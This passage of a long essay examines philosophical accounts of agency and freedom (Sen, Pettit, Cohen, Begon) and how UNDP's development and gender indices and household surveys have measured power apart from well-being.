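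Motives are often mixed, and Keleher's account is less clear about these cases. A politician who works for peace only because she owns shares in a petroleum company gives her voters no effective power. Keleher adds that the voters' wishes need not be her only motive, as long as they are one of them. But suppose the voters' wishes and the shares both motivate her, and the shares alone would have been enough. She would then have pursued peace even if the voters had wanted war. We therefore need to ask both what her reasons are and what she would have done if the voters had wanted something else.

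### Cohen's charge of "athleticism"

Cohen (1993) complained that Sen exaggerated the place of activity in a good life. He agreed with Sen that we should look at what goods do for people, rather than judge their lives by the goods they have or how satisfied they are. But goods do many things for people that people do not do for themselves. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, lists some of Cohen's examples. Food nourishes a baby, even though the baby has not exercised any capability to feed itself. Adults benefit just as passively from a nutrient drip, sunshine, and living in a place without malaria.

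Cohen called everything that goods do for people "midfare". Capability is only one part of midfare, so Cohen thought Sen had argued for the importance of midfare and then wrongly concluded that capability was what mattered. He also thought Sen gave capability an "athletic" character, as though benefits counted only when people achieved them through their own choices and efforts. Pettit compares the resulting picture of a good life to a holiday of early rising, hard walking and brisk swimming, on which nobody is allowed to lounge.

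Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended" and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. Sen had already argued in 1983 that the police can serve a person's liberty by preventing street crime. People who do not want to be mugged are then freer to live as they like, even though the police exercise the control.

But this reply is open to the opposite criticism, which Cohen made in 1994. If I want safe streets and the streets are safe, perhaps I have simply got what I want. Begon sees a dilemma here. Either freedom requires control, and Sen's account of well-being leaves out the cases of the baby and the drip, or it does not, and "freedom" becomes a grand word for getting what one wants. Some of Sen's own remarks suggest the second reading. In one that Begon quotes, he says that a person's freedom can grow when something they value occurs, even if they had nothing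 to do with it.

Pettit defends Sen by distinguishing decisive choice from decisive preference. My choice is decisive if I do the choosing and it settles what happens. My preference is decisive if what I would choose settles what happens, whoever does the choosing. Sen requires only a decisive preference, so he is not committed to athleticism. But my preference is decisive only if I get what I want because I want it, so a preference can be satisfied without being decisive.

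Whether the police pass this test depends on how a town runs them. If they prevent muggings because the citizens want them to, and the citizens would force a change if the police stopped, the citizens' preference is decisive. If the police patrol only to protect the mayor's shops, and this happens to make other streets safer, the citizens get the safety they want by luck.

Pettit describes several ways in which my preferences can control what another person does. That person may follow instructions I give now or gave earlier. They may guess what I want, knowing that I will dismiss them if they guess badly. Or I may leave them alone while the results suit me and intervene only when they don't, which Pettit calls "virtual" control. He thinks citizens can have something like virtual control over a democratic government, which may fear their reaction, respond to activists who speak for them,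 or work under rules that make politicians suffer from their own bad laws.

Pettit himself says that these democratic examples give people only a modest, collective form of this freedom. Virtual control is easy to overestimate because it requires people to notice when the results stop suiting them and to be able to do something about it. A client who never reads the bank statements has no virtual control over a dishonest accountant, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

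### The outcome must follow the preference, whatever it is

Pettit then asks what makes a preference decisive, and gives two conditions. One is that it must be decisive whatever its content. If I am choosing between A and B, I am free only if I would get whichever one I preferred, so it is not enough that I prefer A and get it.

His argument, which goes back to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is that without this condition people could free themselves by changing what they want. A prisoner who wants to leave could train himself to prefer life in prison. He would then have what he prefers, but he would not have gained his freedom, because the door would still be locked.

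Sen accepts the condition, at least as a test of power. He considers a man whose religious practice happens to be the one the state enforces. The man lives exactly as he wants, but his wishes have no influence on the state. Sen agrees that there is good reason to doubt the man's freedom if we are asking what he can bring about. However, Sen also thinks the man has "a freedom of some importance", because someone with unorthodox beliefs might have faced the Inquisition for trying to live as they wished.

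This last step is not very convincing. The man is certainly better off than the heretic, but we can explain this by saying that he can practise his religion and the heretic cannot. We do not have to add that he has some power over religious policy. He has little, as he would discover if his religious beliefs changed.

Sen's next example is the Mughal emperor Akbar, who decreed that nobody should face interference because of religion and that people could convert to any religion they pleased. Most of his subjects were not Muslims and had faced discrimination before. After the decree, each person's preference was decisive over their own religious life, whatever that preference was, so they met the condition that the prisoner failed. But Sen points out that they would have had no power to stop Akbar if he had decided otherwise, so their freedom still depended on him.

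### Nobody may be able to take it away at will

Pettit's other condition rules out this kind of dependence. He calls a preference "favour-dependent" if it is decisive only because someone more powerful is willing to let it be. In his view, people whose preferences are decisive only in this way are not really free. He admits Sen never states the condition explicitly, but he believes Sen's reasoning about prisoners supports it equally well.

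If favour-dependence did not matter, someone whose masters dislike them and constantly interfere in their life could become free by learning to flatter the masters, putting up with humiliation, or hiding what they are doing. Pettit thinks this is absurd, for the same reason that it is absurd to say a prisoner becomes free by learning to like prison.

The parallel is not exact, though. The contented prisoner still cannot leave, and only his feelings have changed. The successful flatterer can now do things he could not do before, such as travel, marry or open a shop. Pettit has shown that the flatterer is not fully free, but he has not ruled out that the flatterer is freer than before.

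Pettit's main example is an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. He gives them food, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. He doesn't mind whether they use any of it, so what they get depends on their preferences, whatever those are. Pettit lets us assume that the potentate will probably remain generous. Even so, Pettit thinks these people lack something important, because they have all this only by one man's grace and favour.

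He then changes the story so that people can protect their benefits by fawning on the potentate and his family. This raises two separate complaints. The first is that the benefits are insecure, which a sufficiently reliable potentate would fix. The second is that his subjects must stay in his favor, which damages their standing as persons. A reliable potentate would not fix this, and might even make it worse, since people have more reason to flatter him when they are sure the benefits will follow.

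Keleher mentions a more ordinary case, a woman who lives in a nice house with good clothes and plenty to eat. She may not be free to choose what to wear or to invite anyone to a meal, and she may lose the house when her husband dies. What she wears does not depend on her preferences, so she fails the condition about content. She may have exactly the home she wants, but only while someone else allows it, so she also fails the condition about favour. A survey of only what she owns or uses would miss both problems.

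Pettit considers the objection that, if security is what matters, a government could guarantee that everyone is fed, housed and educated, without letting anyone refuse. He replies that, on most plausible assumptions, a body strong enough to stop people from opting out could also stop them from opting in, so they would still have to stay in its favour. But compulsory schooling seems to be an exception. A local authority may have the legal power to send truants back to school without having any power to turn pupils away. We therefore can't always derive Pettit's first condition from the other one, so it is needed in its own right.

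### Sen's disabled person

Sen answered Pettit in a symposium in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, with an example about a disabled person who cannot do certain things without help. Sen (2001), in *Reply*, was the last contribution, and he adapted the example for *The Idea of Justice*, where it has three cases:

1. Nobody helps her, so she cannot leave her house.
2. Helpers are always available, through either a local social security system or the goodwill of volunteers. She can go out whenever she wants.
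3. She has well-paid servants who must obey her. She can go out whenever she wants.

The capability approach distinguishes people by what they are able to do, so it separates the unaided person from the other two, who can both go out whenever they like. Pettit's theory belongs to the "republican" tradition, in which people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. By that standard, only the person with servants is free. The unaided person cannot go out, and the person with helpers can do so only as long as they keep coming.

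Sen accepts that the republican view captures a difference between volunteers and servants that the capability approach misses, but he objects to using it alone. If the first two people are equally unfree, then setting up a social security system makes no difference to a disabled person's freedom, and he thinks a theory of justice with this result would have a huge gap. He also gives the example of a district where parents cannot set up a school themselves and must rely on the government. When the school opens, the children are freer to get an education, though neither they nor their parents could have brought this about independently.

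Sen concludes that freedom has several aspects and that we need both views. He adds the "negative" view, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, that people are free as long as no one is actually interfering with them. No one interfered with Akbar's subjects over their religion as long as he kept his word, so someone who relied only on the negative view would overlook their dependence on him.

The gap is narrower than Sen suggests, for two reasons. Pettit says that favour-independence comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will, so he can hold that a disabled person with a regular service is freer than one who relies on a single neighbour. He also says that the potentate's subjects are much better off than they were, though he would not call this a gain in freedom.

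Sen's second case also combines help from volunteers, who can stop coming whenever they like, with help from a care worker whom the local authority must send by law. If the care worker fails to arrive, the disabled person can complain or go to court. Parliament could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly and for everyone, so nobody needs to flatter the care worker. The servants are not completely dependable either, since they could resign or the money could run out. Pettit's condition depends on whether a particular person or body can withdraw the help at will, not on whether the help comes from the state, volunteers or staff.

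*The Idea of Justice* mentions that help from a social security system depends on its context, while help from volunteers may also depend on favour. Sen does not use this difference, though it is often the one that a policy could change. A town that replaces unreliable charity with a legal right to care may not increase what disabled people can do on an ordinary day, but it makes them less dependent on other people's goodwill.

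Some philosophers think that the capability approach can deal with dependence by itself. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* argues that the approach converges with the republican view once we list capabilities for self-respect and dignity, as Nussbaum does, and uses disability as an example. A woman who has to humour the volunteers who help her may then have less capability than one with a legal right to help, even if both go out equally often. Listing these capabilities would identify many of the worst cases of dependence. But a woman with unusually tactful volunteers might keep all her self-respect and still be unable to leave the house if they moved away, so it seems safer to ask about dependence directly.

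Begon goes further than Pettit and says that, for public policy, capability theorists should embrace the athleticism that Sen disowned. She thinks governments should aim to give people control over their lives, including control over which opportunities they have. She objects that the volunteers' goodwill may end, and that people who must court it are not respected as agents. She accepts that Cohen's passive benefits improve people's well-being, and denies only that the proper aim of government is to provide them by any means.

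Begon's position is less athletic than it sounds, because she agrees with Pettit that a decisive preference is enough. She counts the unconscious patient as free if someone gives him the treatment because he prefers it. So "control" in her sense includes what Sen calls effective power, as long as it is secure. She mainly disagrees with Sen about cases like malaria. Serena Olsaretti, a philosopher who defends a less athletic reading of Sen, finds it implausible that we should give people control over whether there is malaria around them, rather than getting rid of it. Begon accepts that her view has this awkward consequence. The consequence is less awkward if the control is collective, so that residents can vote out a council that lets the mosquitoes return, but then no individual has much control.

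### Opportunity and process

An outcome can match a person's preference and still come about in a way that wrongs them, so Sen distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is our ability to achieve what we value, and the process aspect concerns how the result comes about, such as whether we choose it ourselves or someone forces it on us.

Sen gives the example of Kim, who wants to spend Sunday at home. If thugs drag Kim out and throw him in a gutter, he loses both the opportunity to stay in and the freedom to decide. If the thugs instead order him to stay at home and threaten to punish him if he leaves, he spends Sunday as he had planned. The process aspect of his freedom has obviously suffered, but it is less clear whether he has lost any opportunity.

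Sen concludes that Kim has lost some opportunity, though much less than he would have lost in the gutter. Kim has lost none if we look only at where he ends up, but Sen thinks the alternatives matter too, as they do with fasting. Under the thugs' orders, Kim cannot change his mind or go for a walk.

Keleher applies the same idea to voting. A woman intends to vote for Candidate X, but on election day armed supporters of X force her to do so. Her objective is met, and she even marks the ballot herself. Keleher does not count this as an achievement of her agency, because the supporters violated the process aspect of her freedom. The woman may be glad that X got her vote, but she probably also wishes it had not happened this way. Keleher adds that such violations need not involve guns and can be part of daily life under oppressive social arrangements.

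The example also fails Pettit's condition about content, since the gunmen would have made the woman vote for X even if she had preferred Y. It would pass if an armed gang found out voters' preferences and made each of them vote for the candidate they preferred. Each voter's preference would then determine their ballot. The gang would still have wronged the voters, and most of them would be outraged. So a person can have effective power over a result while losing a freedom that matters to them.

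The unconscious patient has no such complaint against the doctor, who also acted on a preference without letting him choose, because he was unable to choose. The voters were able to, and had come to the polling station to do so. For many people, part of the point of voting, like choosing a husband or making a confession, is doing it themselves. Acting on someone's known preference can be the best way to respect them if they cannot choose or would rather not, but it can be an insult if they are able and want to choose.

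The table below applies three tests to four of these cases. Anyone who exercises control or has instrumental agency success passes the first. The second test corresponds to Pettit's condition about content, and the third to his condition about favour. Surveys that cover only who makes a decision mostly test for the first.

| Case | Did the person act? | Would the outcome have changed with their preference? | Could someone withdraw the arrangement at will? |
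|---|---|---|---|
| An unconscious patient whose doctor follows his known wishes | No, though he had made his wishes known earlier | Yes | Yes, if it depends on the doctor's goodwill; no, if the law obliges doctors to follow such wishes |
| A disabled woman whom volunteers help to go out | Yes, she decides when to go and goes | Yes | Yes, the volunteers could stop coming |
| A voter whom armed supporters of X force to vote for X, as she had intended | Yes, but under threat | No | Yes, the gunmen could back a different candidate next time |
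| A citizen who wants peace, when a politician seeks it only for the sake of her oil shares | No | No | Yes, the politician could sell her shares and lose interest |

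## How did the UN's development indices separate power from well-being?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published a Human Development Report in most years since 1990. The reports draw on Sen's idea that development means expanding what people can do and be. They included a measure of freedom or power alongside a measure of well-being twice, in 1991–92 and from 1995 to 2009. UNDP gave up both attempts, and its present indices mix freedom or power with well-being.

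### An index with no freedom in it

The Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP launched in 1990, covers a long life, knowledge and a decent standard of living. UNDP now measures these by life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per head, and rescales each one to run from 0 to 1. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one. Until 2010 the HDI was the simple average of the three scores. Since then it has been their geometric mean, which makes it harder for a country to offset a very bad score with a good one:

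HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Life expectancy and schooling are well-being achievements in Sen's table, and income is only a means to well-being. Azcona, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Construction of a New Twin Set of Indices* that statisticians cannot observe capabilities directly, so they record achieved functionings and assume that inequalities in functionings reflect inequalities in capability.

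None of the three components concerns agency. A government can give its people long lives and good schools while denying them any say in public affairs. UNDP itself later pointed out that Chile under General Pinochet, South Korea under General Park and the countries of the Soviet bloc all had good figures for health and education.

UNDP deliberately left freedom out of its Human Development Index. It wrote in 1990 that human development is incomplete without freedom, and that any index of human development should give freedom adequate weight. But UNDP's *Human Development Report 1991* (1991) described freedom as "easier to talk about than to measure".

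### The freedom indices of 1991 and 1992

In 1991 UNDP tried to measure freedom with its Human Freedom Index. It used 40 criteria that Charles Humana, who compiled the *World Human Rights Guide*, had drawn from UN conventions and other treaties. They include freedom from torture and the rights to travel abroad, practise any religion, marry across religious lines, and run an independent newspaper or trade union. Humana graded violations by how serious they were, but UNDP simplified this to one point for each freedom that a country protected and none for each that it violated. Of the 88 countries with data, Sweden and Denmark scored highest with 38 points, the United States scored 33 and Iraq scored zero.

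Countries with a high HDI tended to have many freedoms, but there were large exceptions that a single combined score would have hidden. Czechoslovakia had an HDI of 0.920 and only 6 freedoms, while Botswana had an HDI of 0.524 and 26 freedoms. Senegal had one of the lowest HDIs in the world, 0.189, but 23 freedoms.

The Human Freedom Index separated civil liberties from social conditions, but it did not draw Sen's distinction between agency and well-being, because it added freedoms of both kinds together. Many of Humana's freedoms, such as freedom from torture, protect a person's own life. Others, such as the freedom to organise an opposition party, mainly help people pursue goals beyond their own lives.

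The scoring was also crude because it allowed only a one or a zero. UNDP asked, for example, whether a country that has revoked a few citizens' passports should count as one that doesn't let its people leave. The data were also old. They came from 1985, before the fall of the Berlin Wall, and 18 of the countries had moved towards greater freedom by the time the index appeared.

UNDP thought merging the two indices was the next logical step but not yet realistic. It lacked up-to-date data, and it worried that, because freedom can vanish overnight, a military coup would make a combined index plunge even if many other aspects of life stayed the same.

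A year later UNDP replaced Humana's list with its own Political Freedom Index. The index had five parts: personal security, the rule of law, freedom of expression, political participation and equality of opportunity. Experts scored each part from 0 to 10 for 104 countries with 92% of the world's population. The published totals match a simple average of the five scores, multiplied by ten. UNDP also considered using only a country's lowest score, which would have been much harsher. A country that scored 1 for personal security and 9 for everything else would get 74 out of 100 by the average but only 10 by the minimum.

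By this time UNDP no longer wanted to merge freedom with the HDI. It repeated the point about timing, and added that a country's HDI depends partly on its economic opportunities, whereas even a very poor government can refrain from censorship and torture. If a poor country became much freer, a combined index would barely rise, because low income and poor health would still hold it down. This is a good argument for measuring freedom and human development separately, and it applies to any measure of power, including the one UNDP introduced three years later.

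It is also an argument for publishing two indices, but UNDP soon went back to one. The 1992 report gave only group averages, such as 84 for countries with a high HDI and 48 for those with a low one, so readers could not look up any country's score. UNDP called its method "no more than a modest start" and suggested that a university or other research centre develop it further. According to Frontline's *Measuring human development*, the index caused so much political controversy that UNDP had to drop it the following year.

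Governments had practical reasons to care about their scores. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Development Report Says Freedom Needed to Spur Economic Progress* (1991) reported that several donor countries intended to consider political freedom when they next distributed aid. Some critics thought UNDP was too lenient. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained in *U.N. Report Backtracks on Link Between Freedom and Development* that UNDP planned to give North Korea almost $22 million for 1992–96, about twelve times as much as South Korea.

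The technical problems were real, but UNDP had described them as reasons for more research. Frontline's explanation better fits how quickly the index disappeared. UNDP returned to the subject in its *Human Development Report 2000*, which was about human rights, but it did not bring back either index.

### The 1995 pair

In 1995, UNDP introduced the Gender-related Development Index (GDI) and the Gender Empowerment Measure (GEM). Dijkstra (2006), in *Towards a Fresh Start in Measuring Gender Equality*, describes the GDI as covering disparities in well-being and the GEM as covering disparities in agency. This is the closest UNDP has come to publishing separate measures of Sen's two categories side by side. Sen developed the method for the GDI with the economist Sudhir Anand.

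The GDI uses the same three dimensions as the HDI but gives a lower score if women and men are unequal. For each dimension, UNDP combined the two sexes' scores with a harmonic mean:

E = 1 / (p_f/X_f + p_m/X_m)

Here X_f and X_m are women's and men's scores, and p_f and p_m are their shares of the population. E is the "equally distributed equivalent", the score that UNDP would judge just as good as the actual scores if both sexes had it. If women score 0.4 and men 0.6, and there are equal numbers of each, E is 0.48. The ordinary average is 0.5, so inequality lowers the country's score by 0.02. UNDP averaged the three values of E to get the GDI.

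Because these deductions are small, a country's GDI was usually very close to its HDI. Dijkstra identifies two further problems. First, inequality in either direction lowers the GDI, so if girls do better at school and men earn more, both gaps reduce a country's score. Second, because income enters as a logarithm, the same income gap lowers a rich country's score less. Dijkstra calculates that where women receive 19% of all income, inequality reduces the income score by 21% if the average income is $1,000, but by only 6% if it is $20,000.

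The GEM also had three components:

- P, for political power, used women's and men's shares of seats in parliament.
- J, for economic participation, used their shares of jobs as legislators, senior officials and managers, and of professional and technical jobs.
- Y, for power over economic resources, used their estimated earned incomes.

UNDP calculated E for each of these, rescaled the results, and took the average:

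GEM = (P + J + Y) / 3

Suppose women are half the population but hold only 10% of the seats in parliament. Then

E = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/90) = 18

In an equal parliament each sex would have 50% of the seats, so UNDP divided the 18% by 50%, which gives P = 18/50 = 0.36. The 18% is only a step towards the final score, not an actual division of seats, since women and men can't both hold 18% of a parliament.

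When the male and female populations are equal, the calculation reduces to P = 4s(1 − s), where s is women's share of the seats. P therefore measures balance between the sexes rather than women's power. A parliament that is 90% female scores 0.36, the same as one that is 10% female. The formula also gives high scores to moderately unequal parliaments, such as 0.84 for one with 30% women. Dijkstra sees no conceptual justification for this and would instead double women's share, so that 10% of the seats would score 0.20.

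The income component caused more trouble because UNDP used actual incomes, not just women's and men's shares, so a country's wealth affected its score. In both imaginary countries below, women receive 40% of all income and hold 10% of the seats in parliament. For simplicity, we divide incomes by UNDP's $40,000 ceiling and ignore the small minimum it also subtracted.

| | Poorer country | Richer country |
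|---|---|---|
| Average income | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Women's average income | $2,400 | $16,000 |
| Men's average income | $3,600 | $24,000 |
| Income component, Y | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Parliamentary component, P | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Women have the same position relative to men in both countries, but the richer one scores 0.41 higher on income. To make up the difference, the poorer country would have to raise women's share of its parliament from 10% to about 26%. UNDP had warned about this problem in 1992, when it wanted to keep political freedom separate from the HDI so that a poor country's progress would be visible.

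In 1996–97 the Dutch foreign ministry commissioned a project to assess the two indices for Benin, Bhutan and Costa Rica. According to *The African Gender and Development Index* (2023), the researchers found that these countries might be ahead of the Netherlands in particular aspects of gender equality, but the Netherlands still ranked above them because income had so much weight.

The two indices overlapped because both counted income, so a country that became richer would improve on both. Income is arguably a form of power, since a woman with $16,000 a year can usually do more for the causes she cares about than a woman with $2,400. But she can also eat better and live longer, which is why the GDI already counted income. UNDP's income figures were weak as well. Dijkstra notes that most countries had no usable data on the ratio of women's to men's wages, so UNDP assumed a ratio of 75% for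 them.

The economists Stephan Klasen and Dana Schüler objected to both indices on similar grounds. Azcona and colleagues summarise the criticism as being that the indices measured overall achievement adjusted for gender inequality, rather than the inequality itself. Dijkstra, who cites Schüler on this point, adds that many academic studies mistakenly used the indices to study how equality relates to economic growth. Such a study would be partly circular, because the measure of equality already includes national income.

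Other critics called the GEM elitist because few women anywhere are members of parliament or senior managers. A woman in parliament has some control over laws, but the number of seats women hold is weak evidence that other women have effective power over those laws.

Dijkstra proposed measuring equality directly, using shares and ratios and leaving out national income. She also argued that an index of equality did not need UNDP's separation of well-being from agency. This is reasonable if the only question is how equal women and men are. But a country could then get the same score for closing its gap in schooling as for closing its gap in political power, so anyone interested in power would have to examine the index's components separately.

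### Merging everything in 2010

In 2010 UNDP replaced the GEM and the original GDI, and its new Gender Inequality Index (GII) put health and power into one number. (A new version of the GDI, which is the ratio of women's HDI to men's, followed in 2014.) The GII has three dimensions:

- H, reproductive health, combines maternal deaths per 100,000 live births with births per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19.
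- M, which UNDP calls empowerment, combines shares of seats in parliament with the percentages of women and men who have secondary education.
- L is the percentage of each sex in the labour force.

For women, H = √(10/maternal deaths × 1/teenage births). Men have no equivalent, so UNDP gives them a health score of 1. M is the square root of the product of its two parts. The scores for each sex are then

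G_f = (H × M_f × L_f)^(1/3) and G_m = (1 × M_m × L_m)^(1/3)

UNDP takes the harmonic mean of G_f and G_m and compares it with a reference value, G*. To find G*, it averages women's and men's scores in each dimension and takes the geometric mean of the three results. Finally,

GII = 1 − (harmonic mean of G_f and G_m) / G*

so that 0 means no inequality.

Suppose women and men in a country are equal in parliament, schooling and work, but there are 250 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and 40 births per 1,000 teenage girls. The women's health index, H, is then √(0.04 × 0.025), or about 0.03, compared with 1 for men. The GII is 0.40, even though women match men on every indicator measured for both sexes. If the country built better maternity clinics, its GII would fall, and a reader might conclude that women had gained power.

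Any account of women's lives should include maternal deaths, but the GII compares them with an arbitrary score for men and then combines the result with real comparisons between the sexes. The demographer Iñaki Permanyer made this criticism in 2013. In a passage that *The African Gender and Development Index* quotes, he called the formula "excessively and unnecessarily confusing" and said that it penalised low-income countries. Azcona and colleagues, who include Permanyer, conclude that the GII measures neither gender equality nor women's empowerment.

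Their main example is Rwanda, which ranked 93rd of 170 countries on the GII for 2021. Few Rwandans of either sex had secondary education (11.4% of women and 16.3% of men), and women were as likely as men to be in the labour force. Azcona and colleagues, citing Klasen among others, attribute the low rank largely to maternal mortality.

The World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index compares women only with men in the same country. Rwanda ranked 6th of 146 countries in 2022. It ranked 108th for education and 59th for health, but 7th for political empowerment. The 2003 constitution had introduced quotas for women, who held a very large share of the seats in parliament. By 2024 Rwanda had fallen to 39th overall.

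Rwanda therefore looked excellent on an index dominated by one political indicator, and mediocre on another, where maternal deaths worsened its rank. Neither rank measures how much power Rwandan women have, which also depends on how much power the parliament has. The 1992 index included questions about free elections and opposition parties to assess this, but UNDP's later gender indices contain no such questions.

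### The twin indices of 2023

In 2023 UNDP and UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, launched a new pair of indices, the Women's Empowerment Index and the Global Gender Parity Index. Azcona and colleagues chose 11 indicators from a list of 160 and set out the full method in 2025.

| Dimension | Women's Empowerment Index | Global Gender Parity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Women whose need for family planning is met by modern methods; teenage birth rate | Fraction of life expectancy spent in good health |
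| Education | Completed secondary education; young people not in work, education or training | The same two indicators |
| Work and finance | Labour force participation among couples with a child under six; ownership of a bank or mobile-money account | The same two indicators |
| Decision-making | Seats in parliament; seats in local government; managerial jobs | The same three indicators |
| Violence | Violence by a partner in the past 12 months | Not included |

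The Empowerment Index uses only women's figures. It rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 1, averages the indicators within each dimension, and takes the geometric mean of the five dimensions. The Parity Index divides women's figures by men's and takes geometric means throughout, so a score of 1 means women do as well as men on average.

The two indices cover 114 countries. The average on the Parity Index is 0.721, so women achieve about 72% of what men achieve. No country reaches 1. The average on the Empowerment Index is close to 0.6.

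Publishing both numbers solves the problem that Permanyer found in the GII. Cameroon and Luxembourg both score about 0.75 on the Parity Index, so their gender gaps are about the same size. On the Empowerment Index, Cameroon scores 0.520 and Luxembourg 0.737. Neither index alone would show that women in Luxembourg are much better off than women in Cameroon but no closer to parity with the men in their own country.

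The new formulas also treat political representation quite differently from the GEM. Here are the scores that the same parliament would get under each method, assuming equal numbers of women and men in the population:

| Method | 10% women | 30% women | 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Empowerment Measure | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Dijkstra's proposal | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Global Gender Parity Index | 0.11 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
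| Women's Empowerment Index | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The last row is lower because a country gets full marks on the Empowerment Index only if women hold 75% of parliamentary seats. This makes some sense for a measure of women's power, which does not stop growing at 50%, but it means a parliament split equally between women and men gets only two-thirds of full marks.

It would be easy to mistake the twin indices for a new version of the 1995 pair. In fact UNDP and UN Women separate the level of women's achievements from their gap with men, and both indices contain health and education as well as political power. Neither isolates agency. Two imaginary countries show what this means for the Empowerment Index:

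| | Health, education, work and violence | Decision-making | Women's Empowerment Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.80 each | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Country B | 0.63 each | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Country A and Country B have the same score for "empowerment". Women in Country A are healthy, well educated and fairly safe, but few hold any office. Women in Country B are worse off in their own lives but have far more say in public decisions.

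The word "empowerment" is partly justified, because Azcona and colleagues define it as the expansion of women's voice, choices and opportunities, and a woman who can read, earn money and decide when to have children has more choices. But most of these choices are about her own life, so Sen would count them as well-being freedom. Only the decision-making dimension is mainly about choices that also affect other people.

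Women's scores for decision-making are also only weakly related to their scores for health and education. Across countries, the correlation is 0.29 with health and 0.34 with education (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), compared with 0.74 between health and education. Timing may partly explain this, as UNDP suggested in 1992. A quota can raise the number of women in parliament at the next election, while raising the share of all adult women who have finished secondary school takes decades.

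Decision-making also has distinct parts. Women's share of seats in parliament correlates at 0.73 with their share in local government, but at only 0.09 with their share of managerial jobs. A country can therefore have many women in politics and few in management, or the reverse. Azcona and colleagues also wanted to include decisions within the home, but too few countries had data.

Neither formula includes national income, which is a clear improvement on the GEM. Even so, the Empowerment Index has a correlation of 0.86 with the HDI, because rich countries tend to have better schools and clinics. In some countries, such as Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Türkiye, women's empowerment is much lower than expected from the HDI. The index's separate dimensions are more useful than its total for comparing women's power with their well-being.

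Even this doesn't work for groups within a country. Azcona and colleagues calculated a version of the Empowerment Index for women by income or wealth. Across 110 countries, the poorest fifth average 0.52 and the richest fifth 0.63. The researchers didn't have decision-making data broken down this way, so the difference reflects only health, education and access to bank accounts. They say the true inequality must be larger.

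### The 2025 report on AI

UNDP's 2025 *Human Development Report*, *A Matter of Choice*, is about artificial intelligence. UNDP argues that excitement about what the technology can do has drawn attention away from people's choices, which matter more. Agency is therefore much more central to this argument than it was to the first HDI.

The statistics have not changed to match. The report's annex contains the HDI, versions of it adjusted for inequality and for pressure on the planet, the two older gender indices (the GDI and the GII) and a poverty index. It has no index of agency, and UNDP does not appear to have introduced one since. If AI made people richer, healthier and better educated, the HDI would rise whether or not they had any influence over how companies and governments used AI. UNDP has published survey figures on how much control people feel they have over their lives, but it does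 not include these figures in the HDI.

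## How do surveys measure a person's agency?

Researchers mostly measure agency by interviewing people. They ask who makes certain decisions, why people act as they do, or how much people think they could change. Interviews can reveal differences that don't appear in national figures, such as whether a woman in a country with many female members of parliament can decide what to plant in her own field. But when Alkire reviewed the existing questions in 2008, she found that most recorded control. Few covered effective power, where outcomes follow what a person would choose, no matter who carries them out. All of them concerned goals for the respondent's own life, or for people and groups close to her.

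Alkire judges the questions against a list of features that she draws from Sen:

- People have many goals, so someone may have a lot of agency in one area of life and very little in another.
- Agency includes effective power as well as control.
- Agency can serve goals that do nothing for the person's own well-being.
- The goals must be ones that the person values and has reason to value.

She thinks researchers need two measures for the requirement about value. "Autonomy" is whether people can act on behalf of what they themselves value. "Ability" is whether they can do things that researchers assume they have reason to value, such as voting, taking a child to hospital or travelling alone to the next town. The two usually go together, but a woman whose neighbours or local militia push her into voting has the ability to vote but lacks autonomy in doing so.

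### Why assets and schooling are poor substitutes

The most common measures in 2008 recorded whether people could read, owned land or tools, listened to the radio or belonged to organisations, without asking about agency directly. Researchers assumed that people who had more of these things had more agency. Such facts are easy to collect. Alkire compares this to reading Adam Smith on the day-labourer's shame at lacking a linen shirt, and then measuring shame by counting linen shirts.

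She imagines two farmers who own the same amount of land and the same tools. One would like to play the guitar in the city, but stays because his parents are getting old. The other loves farming and hopes to farm all her life. A measure based on assets gives them equal scores, though only the second is doing the work she wants to do. The first may also be pursuing a goal he values, since he cares about his parents, but data on his assets can't show whether he is.

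Agency can also change while assets stay the same. A wife may gain more say at home because an assertive aunt moves in nearby, or because her husband falls ill or takes a course on gender roles. Researchers who recorded only her land and schooling would miss the change.

Some measures of agency also make it hard to test whether agency helps people escape poverty. Country studies in Ethiopia, Nepal and Honduras used literacy and income as signs of agency, but both are also standard measures of poverty, so comparing agency with poverty partly means comparing the same figures with themselves. UNDP had a similar problem when it counted income in both of its 1995 gender indices.

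### Who decides in the household?

The best-known direct question comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a large programme of household surveys in low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers ask a woman whether she, her husband, the two of them jointly, or someone else usually makes the decisions about each of six matters: the money she earns, her husband's earnings, her own health care, major household purchases, purchases for daily needs, and visits to her family or relatives. A researcher can count the matters in which she has a say. A woman who decides alone about daily purchases and jointly about her health care, and has no say in the rest, would score 2 out of 6.

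It is unclear whether joint decisions should count as much as sole ones. Judge and Walton point out in *Concepts and Measures of Agency, Empowerment, and Related Issues* that survey answers show whether a woman takes part in a decision, but not whether she influences it. For example, a husband who tells his wife what he plans to buy and waits for her to nod may sincerely call this a joint decision.

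A low score can also mislead, because some people are glad to leave certain decisions to someone else. Ruth Alsop and Nina Heinsohn, who reviewed measures of empowerment for the World Bank, therefore recommended asking respondents whether they could make each decision they have no part in if they wished to. A wife who leaves the shopping to her husband but could take it over at any time has something like Pettit's virtual control, but she would give the same answer to the original question as a wife who could not take it over and so lacks that control.

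The follow-up question is a clear improvement, but a woman may answer "yes" only because her husband is easygoing at the moment. Interviewers do not ask whether he could change his mind, so her answer does not show whether her freedom depends on his favour. The question also asks about making the decision, not getting the result. A woman may be free to decide to see a doctor but find no one at the clinic to treat her.

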